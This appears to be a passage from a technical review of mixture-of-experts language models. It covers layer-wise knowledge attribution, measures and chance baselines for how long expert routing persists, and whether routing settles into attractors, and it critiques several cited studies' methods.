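| Type of fact | Qwen1.5-MoE, normal | Qwen1.5-MoE, blocked | OLMoE, normal | OLMoE, blocked |
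|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The abstract compares a 43% drop on geography in Qwen1.5-MoE with a 76% drop in OLMoE. In the preprint's table, however, OLMoE's score for capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24%, so the abstract's 76% seems to be the remaining score, not the loss. Qwen1.5-MoE, the deeper model, lost more on capitals, though OLMoE lost more on the other four types of fact.

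Comparing these two models can't show that depth caused the difference. Qwen1.5-MoE has 24 layers and OLMoE has 16, but Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert that keeps running when the experimenters block the routed ones. The models also differ in training data and in the number of experts used per token, and ten experts are a larger share of OLMoE's 1,024 than of Qwen1.5-MoE's 1,440. Isolating the effect of depth would require several models with different numbers of layers but otherwise the same design and training data.

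Checkpoints saved during training can show when layers take on their roles, which finished models can't. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues extend this kind of knowledge attribution to the pre-training of mixture-of-experts and dense models. Depth can also confound such comparisons. For example, the dense OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMoE, so a difference between the two could come from depth, sparsity or both.

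### Agreement on the middle layers

"Middle" covers quite different parts of the stack in these experiments. The table counts all layers from one.

| Experiment | Model | "Middle" layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards task experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 | 15–73% |
| Steering towards task experts | Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 | 22–53% |
| Steering towards task experts | gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 | 13–79% |
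| Steering towards shared experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11–40 | 21–83% |
| Masking exclusive experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23–27 | 46–56% |
| Measuring gains on facts | Qwen1.5-MoE | 14–19 | 54–79% |

Much of what the multilingual studies call the middle would fall into Li and colleagues' early stage, which covers the first 54% of Qwen1.5-MoE and contributes little of the measured gain. These findings are compatible because layers can represent a question in a form that several languages share before they make the answer more probable.

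Other results also suggest that routing in the middle layers depends more on content and less on wording. When Athmaram and colleagues steered the middle layers of Qwen3 using a religion path built from Chinese tokens, English religion words became more probable. Hayashi and colleagues found that token identity affected routing less in the middle layers than in the first layer. However, many of these results come from one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their agreement is weaker evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general than the number of studies suggests.

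### Conflicting results on the late layers

The late layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for prompts on unrelated topics, but the multilingual studies found that late routing differs strongly between languages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain the gpt-oss-20b result by proposing that late hidden states represent the model's upcoming output. This could account for both results, since a French sentence and its English translation require different words. Masking late experts in Qwen3 changed the language of its answers, as this explanation would predict.

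Studies also disagree about how much the late layers matter. Removing experts had its largest effect in OLMoE's last layer, and Li and colleagues' gains peak near the last layer, but masking late experts barely affected Qwen3's accuracy on French mathematics. The choice of measure could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives "trois" a probability of 0.8, and removing a late expert moves half of that probability to "three". The loss on the French text rises by 0.69 nats, but a test that accepts the right number in any language would show no change.

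Swahili doesn't fit this explanation. With its late experts masked, Qwen3 still gave 85.6% of its answers in Swahili, down from 90.8%, but its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.4%. A switch to another language can't account for most of that loss. Masking the late experts may have garbled the Swahili the model wrote, so that it had to continue its reasoning from garbled steps.

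## How long routing persists from token to token

A standard router reads only the current token's hidden state, so it has no record of which experts ran for earlier tokens. Neighbouring tokens can still use the same experts if their hidden states are similar in the directions that the router reads. Attention makes this likely because it adds information about much the same preceding text to both tokens. An expert that runs for one token can affect the routing of later tokens only by changing a hidden state that attention then reads.

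How long an expert stays in use is a clue to what it does. An expert should stay in use throughout a topic if it handles that topic, but run only when certain words appear if it handles those words. Most of the measurements come from engineers, who care because frequent changes of expert slow down a model that doesn't fit in GPU memory.

### Five measures of persistence

Suppose a layer that runs two experts per token makes these choices for five tokens in a row:

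| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, highest score first | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 4 | 4, 1 |

The repeat rate is the share of tokens whose top expert is the same as the previous token's. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Set overlap compares all the selected experts. If $S_t$ is the expert set at token $t$, the overlap at a token lag of $d$ is

$$O(d) = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|S_t \cap S_{t+d}\bigr|$$

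At lag 1, the four pairs of adjacent tokens share 1, 2, 1 and 1 experts, which is 5 out of a possible 8, so the overlap is 62.5%. At lag 4, tokens 1 and 5 share one expert out of a possible two, so the overlap is 50%.

The switch rate is the share of steps at which the set changes at all. It is 75% in the example, because only tokens 2 and 3 have the same set. The switch rate can therefore be high even when the overlap is high.

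A fourth measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the router's probabilities for two tokens $d$ positions apart. Bandarkar and colleagues used the same divergence to compare languages. It hardly changes when two nearly tied experts swap places, whereas the repeat rate counts that as a full change.

Segment-level consistency measures how well one fixed group of experts could serve a whole stretch of text. For the five tokens above, the best group is experts 1, 3 and 4. It covers 9 of the 10 selections, but keeping three experts available for five tokens counts as 15 predictions, of which only 9 are right. The F1 score is therefore 0.72.

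### How much overlap chance produces

Two tokens will share some experts even if the router chooses for each one independently. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of tokens for which expert $i$ runs, so that the $\pi_i$ add up to $k$. Two independent tokens both use expert $i$ with probability $\pi_i^2$, and the expected number of shared experts is the sum of these squares. If all $N$ experts run equally often, each $\pi_i$ is $k/N$ and the sum is $k^2/N$. In general,

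$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i^2 = \frac{k^2}{N} + N\sigma^2 = \frac{k^2}{N}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{(k/N)^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the usage rates. Since $\sigma^2$ can't be negative, chance overlap is never below $k^2/N$, and uneven use always raises it.

Uneven expert use can raise chance overlap well above $k^2/N$. Suppose a layer runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token and routes tokens independently. If it uses all the experts equally, two tokens share 0.5 experts on average. If 16 experts each run for a quarter of the tokens and the other 112 share the remaining work equally, the average is 1.14. Someone who used $k^2/N$ as the chance level would find more than twice that overlap and might conclude that routing persists. The standing committee that Wang and colleagues describe would raise overlap in the same way.

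Whether routing counts as persistent depends on whether the usage rates come from a whole collection of texts or from a single text. Suppose experts A and B compete for one place. In texts on one topic, the topic adds 1 to A's lead over B at every token, and individual words add anything from −3 to 3 with equal probability. A then wins for two thirds of the tokens, so two tokens at any distance in the text use the same expert with probability 4/9 + 1/9, or 56%. If texts on another topic favour B just as strongly, each expert handles half of all the tokens in the collection, and the probability of a match by chance is 50%. Routing therefore persists through the whole text when compared with this 50%, but not when compared with the text's own usage rates, because shuffling the routing decisions among its tokens would leave the 56% unchanged.

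The first comparison detects anything that keeps an expert in use throughout a text, such as its topic or language, while the second isolates similarity between nearby tokens.

### Mixtral's repeated experts

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues published an early table of repeat rates along with their search for topic experts in Mixtral. They counted how often neighbouring tokens had the same top expert, and how often they shared at least one of their two experts. If routing were random and used all eight experts equally, neighbouring tokens would have the same top expert 1/8 of the time, or 12.5%. They would share at least one expert about 46% of the time, since the probability that both of the next token's experts are new is 6/8 × 5/7. The table gives percentages for five of the eight kinds of text.

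| Text | Same top expert, layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 | At least one shared, layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| arXiv papers | 14.0 | 27.9 | 22.7 | 46.5 | 62.3 | 52.9 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 14.1 | 28.4 | 19.7 | 44.9 | 67.0 | 44.5 |
| GitHub code | 14.9 | 28.1 | 19.7 | 49.9 | 66.9 | 49.2 |
| Gutenberg books | 13.9 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 63.1 | 52.2 |
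| Wikipedia | 14.4 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 51.8 |

In the first layer, repeats were barely more common than expected by chance. In the middle layer, the top expert repeated about twice as often as it would by chance, and the last layer mostly fell between the two. This fits the attention-based explanation, because neighbouring tokens are usually different words and their hidden states come to share context mostly after the first layer.

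Uneven use of experts can't easily explain the middle layer's repeat rate of 28%. To produce that rate without persistence, one expert would have to be the first choice for about half of all tokens, with the other seven sharing the rest, but Mixtral uses its experts nearly equally.

The two measures can also fall on opposite sides of chance. For synthetic mathematics, the top expert in the last layer repeated more often than chance (19.7%), but the share of neighbours with any expert in common was slightly below chance (44.5%). All these figures are for neighbouring tokens, so they don't show how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

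### One shared expert in eight

Later measurements found a similar amount of overlap in other models. Zhao, Bunescu and colleagues (2026), in *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference*, analysed DeepSeek, Qwen and Mixtral models on news summaries, code and mathematics. Expert sets for consecutive generated tokens overlapped nearly twice as much as the $k^2/N$ expected by chance.

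In a model with many small experts, an overlap of twice chance is still small. With $k = 8$ and $N = 128$, two tokens routed at random would share half an expert on average, so at twice chance, neighbouring tokens share one of their eight. A system that kept only the previous token's experts in fast memory would have to fetch about seven of the next token's eight from elsewhere.

The comparison also uses the baseline for equal expert use. Zhao and colleagues measured each model on one kind of task at a time, and a single task is likely to favour some experts, so part of the excess could come from those preferences. Calculating the sum of squared usage rates for each task, or pairing tokens from different positions in the same text, would separate the effect of these preferences from persistence between neighbouring tokens.

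Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025) studied four much larger models using more than 24,000 requests in *Patterns behind Chaos*. For each expert that ran at one token, they ranked the experts in the same layer by how likely each was to run at the next token, then measured the share of the total probability that the top 20% covered.

| Model | Total parameters | Probability covered by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
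| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 billion | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 47% |

If every expert were equally likely to come next, the top 20% would cover 20% of the probability. All four models are well above that, so the current expert helps to predict the next one. But this measures predictability, not specifically persistence. If experts 1 and 2 always alternated, a single candidate would cover 100% of the probability, although neither expert ever ran twice in a row. Popular experts also raise the figure, because they rank highly whichever expert ran before.

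Yu and colleagues' plots of these probabilities show all three effects. Bright vertical lines mark experts that are likely to run after any other expert, scattered dots mark particular pairs in which one expert tends to follow the other, and a bright diagonal marks experts that tend to run again. The diagonal appears in all the models, mainly in the higher layers they plotted (17 and 43) and not in layers 1 and 3. This agrees with the difference between Mixtral's first and middle layers.

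The same paper also compared which experts the model used while processing a prompt and while generating the answer. The five most-used experts during the prompt included about 60% of the five most-used during the answer, and for the top 20 the figure was 90%. Some of this overlap may come from routing that persists over hundreds of tokens, but experts that are popular in every request would produce the same overlap.

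### Consistency over longer segments

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading*, tested whether a fixed group of experts could cover longer stretches of text. They ran 22,528 samples of 512 tokens each, from web pages, books, code, chat and other sources, through 20 mixture-of-experts models. For every segment of $m$ tokens, they counted how many times each expert ran ($f$). They then put an expert in the segment's fixed group if $f$ passed a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score over all segments:

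$$F_1 = \frac{2 \sum_{\text{chosen}} f}{m \times (\text{number chosen}) + \sum_{\text{all}} f}$$

Most models scored about the same with segments of 4 tokens. The scores diverged as the segments got longer, and the ranking of the models stayed the same from 16 tokens on.

A router that chose at random would not score zero, so these scores also need a chance level. If experts are used equally and tokens are routed independently, $f$ follows a binomial distribution, which makes the random score easy to calculate. This score is higher for models that run a larger share of their experts. The table compares it with the measured scores for segments of 16 tokens. The last column applies the formula for uneven use to Liang and colleagues' figures for each model's usage rates, read here as percentage points.

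| Model | Share of routed experts active | Measured score | Random score with equal use | Factor by which uneven use raises chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE-v2 | 1/4 | 78.2 | 45 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1/16 | 54.1 | 24 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1/8 | 52.0 | 32 | 1.2 |
| OLMoE | 1/8 | 50.9 | 32 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral | 1/4 | 49.4 | 45 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3/32 | 37.9 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1/15 | 30.7 | 24 | 1.0 |

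Mixtral and OLMoE have nearly the same score, but Mixtral is only about 4 points above the random level, while OLMoE is 19 points above it. Mixtral's repeats in the middle layers therefore seem to be mostly short-lived. Its fixed groups also had to include five of its eight experts, about two and a half times as many as run for one token. A random router would need groups nearly as large.

LLaMA-MoE-v2 has the highest score because it runs a few experts almost all the time, and a fixed group of those experts would score well on any text in any order. Qwen3 has the strongest evidence of real consistency, since it scores 30 points above the random level while using its experts fairly evenly.

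Chance could also explain some of the differences in routing consistency that Liang and colleagues found between models. They trained small models based on OLMoE, and one with more active experts scored 55.7%, compared with 43.6% for the standard version. They suggest that having more possible sets of experts lets the router adjust in smaller steps. But if the standard version kept OLMoE's 8 active experts out of 64, doubling that to 16 would raise the score for random routing from 32% to 45%, about as much as the measured rise. Adding one shared expert lowered the score to 41.4%, and adding two lowered it to 38.8%. Chance may explain part of that drop too, because each shared expert replaces a routed one.

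Load balancing had a clearer effect. The small model's score rose to 56.4% without a balancing loss and fell to 36.4% with a stronger one. But without the loss, the model also used its experts very unevenly, with more than three times the standard deviation of the standard version, so its higher score may reflect a fixed preference for certain experts rather than persistence from token to token.

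In Qwen3, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE, experts that specialise in one kind of text also run more consistently from token to token. Specialising in particular input tokens has little or no relationship with consistency, or a negative one in some models. This pattern would be expected if persistence comes mainly from the subject or style of a text. That would also explain how a model can use a few experts heavily within each text and still use all of them about equally overall.

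### Why the set changes at almost every token

Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, seem to contradict these findings. They had gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B write 256 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts and found switch rates of 94 to 100%. They conclude that expert selection shows little continuity.

The disagreement comes from the measure. In this test, a switch occurs whenever the next token is routed to an expert outside the current set, so replacing one expert counts as much as replacing them all. Qwen3-Next runs 10 of 512 experts per token. If it kept nine and changed one at every token, its switch rate would be 100% and its overlap 90%.

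The switch rate of about 95% for gpt-oss-20b is evidence of persistence when compared with chance. It means that all four active experts stayed the same for about 5% of tokens, while random routing with equal use would repeat a set only once in 35,960 tokens. If each expert had an independent 47% chance of running again, the whole set would repeat about 5% of the time. With ten active experts and the same 47% chance, it would repeat only about once in 1,900 tokens. Switch rates are therefore a poor measure of persistence in models that run many experts, and they make such models look less stable than they are.

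Shen and Henderson also used a looser definition of a switch. They allowed gpt-oss-20b a pool of the 16 highest-scoring experts per layer at one token, and counted a switch only when a later token needed an expert outside the pool. The switch rate fell to between 55 and 59% on three benchmarks. Random routing would switch at 95% of tokens, because four random experts would all be in a given pool of 16 only 5% of the time. Even so, the pool lasted less than two tokens on average.

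### Training a model to switch less

Shen and Henderson then trained gpt-oss-20b to keep its pools for longer. They added a small controller to each layer that either keeps the current pool of 16 experts or selects a new one at every token. The router can select only experts in the pool. Training rewards the model for predicting next-token probabilities close to the original model's, and a fixed penalty for each switch discourages changes that bring too little benefit. Training also adjusts the router and adds small trainable matrices to the experts and attention.

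| Test | Switch rate, original | Switch rate, trained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy with the 16 most-used experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 58.6% | 4.1% | 71.5% | 64.0% | 53.5% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 4.2% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% |
| MMMLU (multilingual) | 54.5% | 4.2% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 42.0% |

A pool now lasted about 24 tokens on average, but accuracy was 7 to 8 percentage points lower. With a larger penalty per switch, the switch rate fell to 1.2% and accuracy to between 49.5 and 63.0%. Accuracy was much lower with pools of eight experts, at 27.5% on MATH even with a switch rate of 9%. Each score comes from 200 questions and one training run, and has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points.

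The baseline for the drop below 5% is the 55 to 59% measured with pools of 16, not the 94 to 100% measured with exact sets. The trained router still picks 4 experts from the pool for every token, so the set of experts that runs may change nearly as often as before.

The trained model did better than one restricted permanently to each layer's 16 most-used experts, which suggests that changing the pool occasionally helps. However, only the trained model was fine-tuned, which may explain part of the gap. Fine-tuning the restricted model in the same way would show how much comes from switching.

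*ReMoE* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller change, fine-tuning only the routers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. The loss rewards assigning high probability to the previous token's experts and penalises moving far from the original router's probabilities. Overlap between the expert sets of neighbouring tokens rose by 26.4% and 27.2%, respectively, and the models did about as well as before on other tasks. Removing the penalty increased overlap further but made the models worse at predicting text.

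The fine-tuned router is still a linear map without memory. It could raise overlap by giving more weight to directions in which the hidden state changes slowly, which would be a real increase in persistence. But Zhu and colleagues also switched off the load-balancing loss and accepted somewhat more uneven expert use. Sending more tokens to popular experts would also raise overlap, so the gain should be compared with the change in the sum of squared usage rates.

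### How long hidden-state features last

If routing persists because hidden states do, it should help to know how long hidden states retain information. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured this in five language models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. All five are dense, so the results apply to mixture-of-experts models only by analogy.

Their first measure is the autocorrelation of a layer, which is the average dot product between hidden states $\tau$ tokens apart, after centring and scaling:

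$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T\bigr]$$

If we apply this to the tokens themselves, the result before scaling is the probability that two tokens are identical minus the sum of the squared token frequencies. Expert overlap needs the same correction for chance. The second measure is the number of consecutive tokens for which a sparse-autoencoder feature stays active.

Both measures rose with depth, although the typical length of a feature's active stretch levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. To check whether this was because features in later layers occur more often, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, which keeps each feature's frequency but destroys the order. Most of the rise in feature persistence disappeared, so it depended on token order. The autocorrelation fell to a constant level that reflects what all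 the tokens in a text have in common. When the researchers removed this constant, the remaining autocorrelation stopped rising around the middle of the model.

This resembles the pattern in Mixtral, where repeats were rare in the first layer and most common in the middle one. The same shuffling test would work on routing. An experimenter would measure overlap at each lag, shuffle the routing decisions within each text, and measure again. Any overlap that remained would come from experts that the text uses throughout.

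Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, followed individual features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, which are also dense. After a feature became active, they measured how much of the increase along its direction $d_j$ was left $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_j \cdot x_{t+\tau} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[d_j \cdot x_t]}{\mathbb{E}[d_j \cdot x_t \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[d_j \cdot x_t]}$$

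A value of 1 means the full increase remains, and 0 means the hidden state has returned to its average. The signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents. Since both kinds of text contain normal sentences, the difference must come from the wider context.

They then trained autoencoders in which each feature has its own memory, updated at every token by $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda) a_t$, where $a_t$ is the feature's new activation. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about 35% of an old value remains after 10 tokens, and with $\lambda = 0.99$, about 37% remains after 100. After training, $\lambda$ was small for most features and large for a few. The slow features, those with large $\lambda$, carried information about a text's subject. In a security test, a planted malicious instruction stayed detectable in them for longer than in other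 features, up to 350 tokens later.

This memory is part of the autoencoder, not the language model, so the values of $R_j(\tau)$, which are computed directly from hidden states, better indicate what could keep an expert active from token to token.

Even a signal that never fades may have little effect on which experts run. In the earlier example with experts A and B, the topic contributed the same amount at every token, yet neighbouring tokens used different experts 44% of the time because individual words outweighed it. How much long-lasting features make routing persist depends on how strongly the router weights them compared with features of the current word.

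### Timing the response to a change of topic

Overlap statistics can't show whether routing is stable because the context holds it in place or because neighbouring words happen to need similar experts. An experiment that changes the topic partway through a text could separate the two:

1. Choose a passage, for instance on cooking. Put it after a passage on an unrelated topic such as contract law, and separately after each of two other cooking passages. All three opening passages have the same length.
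2. Run the three texts through the model and record the expert sets for the final passage at every layer.
3. At each token of that passage, measure the overlap between the text that changed topic and one that didn't, $O_{\text{change}}(s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens since the passage began. Also measure the overlap between the two texts that stayed on cooking, $O_{\text{same}}(s)$.
4. Find how many tokens it takes for the gap $O_{\text{same}}(s) - O_{\text{change}}(s)$ to fall to half of its initial size.

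The compared tokens are identical and in the same positions, so neither word identity nor popular experts can create the gap. Suppose the overlap at the first token is 50% after the legal passage and 70% between the two cooking texts. If this 20-point gap halves after 12 tokens, the response time is 12 tokens. A response time of a few tokens would mean that routing mostly follows the current words, while a gap that lasted for hundreds of tokens would mean that the earlier text still affects the choice of experts. If persistence comes from shared context, the gap should be small in the first layers and last longer in the middle ones.

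Luo and colleagues used similar texts, made by joining MMLU segments on different subjects. Their slow features tracked the current subject across the joins, but the models they tested were dense and so had no routing to measure.

Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, tested routing at a change of domain in toy models with four experts. One token before the change, the ordinary router gave the next domain's expert a probability of only 0.006, unsurprisingly, because it received only the current input, which still belonged to the old domain. Adding a decaying memory of earlier inputs raised the probability to 0.301, and also adding a predictor of the next input raised it to 0.748.

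The predictor worked because the memory had filled to a recognisable level by the time a change was due. This works when each domain lasts for a set number of steps, but topics in ordinary text rarely change at fixed intervals. Wong also describes standard routers as using information only from the current token, which is true of the toy router but not of routers in a transformer. The toy result is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a pretrained model would respond.

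## Whether routing has attractors

Neighbouring tokens often use the same experts, and models sometimes fall into a pattern of text that they don't leave. Both observations suggest an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. If routing had attractors, a few early choices of expert could commit a model to a behaviour, and only a large enough disturbance would change it.

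Researchers apply the word "attractor" to four different processes: generating text token by token, passing a token through the layers, training a router, and holding a conversation between two models. Evidence about one process is of little use for understanding the others, because each carries something different from one step to the next.

### A one-variable example

Suppose a number $x$ changes at each step according to the rule

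$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + \operatorname{sign}(x_t) + h$$

The sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and $h$ is an outside input. Expert A runs when $x$ is positive, and expert B runs when $x$ is negative.

With $h = 0$, a start at 1 leads to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, while a start at −1 leads towards −2. Both 2 and −2 are attractors. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the basin of 2 is all positive numbers and the basin of −2 is all negative numbers. If a disturbance moves $x$ from 2 to 0.4, the next values are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, so $x$ returns towards 2. If the disturbance moves $x$ to −0.4 instead, the next values are −1.2 and −1.6, and expert B keeps running.

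Hysteresis means that the state depends on past inputs as well as the current one. Suppose $x$ is at −2 and $h$ slowly rises from 0. Expert B keeps running until $h$ passes 1, when $x$ jumps to about 4 and expert A takes over. If $h$ then falls, A keeps running until $h$ drops below −1. So at $h = 0$ either expert may be running, depending on where $h$ was before.

The example suggests three tests for routing:

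- It returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance.
- It reaches that pattern from different starting points.
- It depends on its history when the current input is held fixed.

A system with only one attractor can pass the first two tests, but hysteresis requires at least two.

### Why persistence is not enough

A router with no memory can also use the same expert for a long time. Suppose expert A runs when $h$ is positive and expert B runs otherwise, and $h$ falls steadily from 1 to −1 over 200 tokens. Expert A then runs for about the first 100 tokens and B for the rest, only because the input changes slowly. High overlap between the expert sets of nearby tokens therefore can't show that routing has an attractor.

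Seeing routing return to the same expert after a disturbance can be just as uninformative. If an experimenter forces expert B to run at token 50 in this example, expert A returns at token 51 because the change does not persist. A useful disturbance has to alter something that later steps use.

A standard router reads only the current hidden state, so it can't have hysteresis by itself. Any memory must be in the text so far and in the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens.

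This memory makes routing depend on context, which is not the same as hysteresis. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's small models, the experts selected for the word "bank" were 86% different between two contexts, but the word's hidden state differed too. Javat and Kazakov come closer to the third test because they built routers that read a separate memory. When they kept the hidden state fixed and removed the memory's contribution, the top two experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in their SmolLM2 models and 69.9% in their Gemma models. These routers depend on stored information, but the memory builds up across layers, and removing it doesn't show whether routing would settle into different stable patterns after different histories.

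### Digits that continue after steering stops

Athmaram and colleagues came closest to testing a disturbance during generation. They forced Qwen3-30B-A3B onto the expert path for clock times during only some of the 12 tokens it generated. The table gives the share of the whole output that was digits, averaged over 30 prompts.

| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| The first | 0.21 |
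| The first four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

The effect clearly outlasted the steering. If steering worked only while it was on, four tokens at 0.79 and eight at 0.085 would average about 0.32, well below the measured 0.60. The expected average is probably even lower, because the measure counts characters and a digit is shorter than a word.

The written digits may sustain the run, as Athmaram and colleagues suggest, but the forced experts also change the hidden states of the first four tokens, and attention can still read the resulting keys and values after the steering ends. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes, and it measures the share of digits rather than which experts ran after the steering ended.

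Four runs could separate them by varying the text and the routing of the first four tokens independently:

| First four tokens | Clock-time experts forced | Experts chosen normally |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | The steered run | The same digits inserted as ordinary text |
| The model's usual text | The usual text inserted while steering | The unsteered run |

After the fourth token, the model would generate and route tokens without intervention in all four runs. If the inserted digits produced as long a run of digits as steering did, the text would be enough to explain the effect. If two runs with the same text continued differently, the stored keys and values would matter as well. The experimenter would also need to record how often the router sent later tokens to the clock-time experts without steering. A difference that faded after a few tokens would show memory, while one that persisted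 through further small disturbances would be evidence of an attractor.

### Experts inside a repetition loop

A model that repeats itself until it runs out of space looks even more like a system stuck in an attractor. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied such loops in four Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model listed 47 mostly correct entries and then gave "Volans" for all the others. Neither rewording the prompt nor most changes to token sampling prevented the loops, so the repeated text passes a rough version of the first two tests.

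Three of the four models are dense, so loops don't require routing. In the mixture-of-experts model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, the researchers compared expert use before and during one loop. Three of the model's 3,840 experts went from running for under 6% of tokens to over 60%. Masking these three reduced verbatim loops from 6 to 2 out of 64 generations, a difference small enough to be chance. In tests on new prompts and seeds, the researchers found no clear difference between masking these experts and masking random ones in the same layers.

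The change in routing may also result from the loop, since repeated text produces similar hidden states. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) reports that repetitive prompts alone concentrate routing on a fixed set of experts in Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Lazaridis and colleagues refer to "alternate attractors" when discussing re-routing, but comparing expert use before and during a loop doesn't test whether the routing would recover from a disturbance.

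### Commitment to a false answer

The most explicit claim about attractors in generation comes from Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*. The experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a dense model with no experts or routers, so they can support an attractor in generation but not in routing. They have three steps:

1. Sample 20 completions for each of 61 prompts, and keep the prompts that produce at least two correct answers and two false ones. There were 27. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", three completions were correct and 17 were false.
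2. Save the hidden states from correct and false completions of the same prompt.
3. Replace the hidden state at one layer and one token of a correct run with the saved state from a false run, or the reverse. Let the model continue, and check whether the answer changes sides.

Akarlar ran 24 trials for each layer and direction, using eight of the prompts.

| Change | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
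|---|---|---|
| Correct run becomes false | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| False run becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar interprets the asymmetry as a basin of false answers that is easy to enter and hard to leave. However, the two directions need different baselines. Resampling without any intervention gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Akarlar doesn't report how often it gave a false one, but the rate could be close to 87.5%. Replacing the hidden state might therefore just disrupt the correct run, and the model then gives its usual answer. A better control would replace the state in a correct run with one from another correct run.

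Akarlar also claims that correcting a false run takes sustained intervention, citing a rise in the success rate at layer 20 from 12.5% with one replaced state to 33.3% with four. But other reported tests that replaced one state at the same layer and token succeeded 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% of the time. With only 24 trials per test, the increase could easily be noise.

The two kinds of run have different text from the first token on. As with the digits, the words already written could keep the model on the same answer without any further commitment in the hidden states. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the effects of this first split, not its cause, and calls the results for the best layers exploratory.

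### Routing when a model repeats its layers

Each layer of an ordinary model has its own experts, so returning to the same expert has no clear meaning. Labzin and colleagues fitted one linear rule to the routing signals of successive layers, which makes it possible to compare layers, but a linear rule can't have two separate attractors.

A looped model makes the question easier to test because it applies the same layers to a token several times. In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters that can repeat its middle 24 layers up to four times. By the fourth pass, tokens kept only 53% of the experts they had used on the first. Yet the overall use of each expert barely changed between the two passes (cosine similarity 0.978), so tokens must have exchanged experts with one another.

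The 53% figure doesn't show whether routing had settled. A token might change half its experts on the second pass and then keep the new set, or it might change experts on every pass. Comparing the third pass with the fourth would help distinguish these cases. To test for an attractor, an experimenter could force different experts on the first pass, let the router choose freely afterwards, and check whether the later choices converge.

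Ladhak and colleagues also trained a version that reused the first pass's experts and gate weights on every later pass. This reduced training time per update by 11.7% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Later passes can therefore improve the hidden state without changing the routing, at least when the model is trained that way. The routing in this version is not an attractor, because the designers fixed it in advance.

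### Attractors in router training

During training, the router's weights carry information from one update to the next, so feedback between an expert's load and its quality can produce attractors. Load balancing counteracts this feedback.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the process to two experts with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each time the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to $a$. Both scores also decay at a rate $\gamma$, and an outside bias $h$ favours one expert. For many small updates, the difference $y = r_1 - r_2$ follows

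$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h$$

The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' selection probabilities. These probabilities respond more sharply to the scores when the temperature $T$ is lower.

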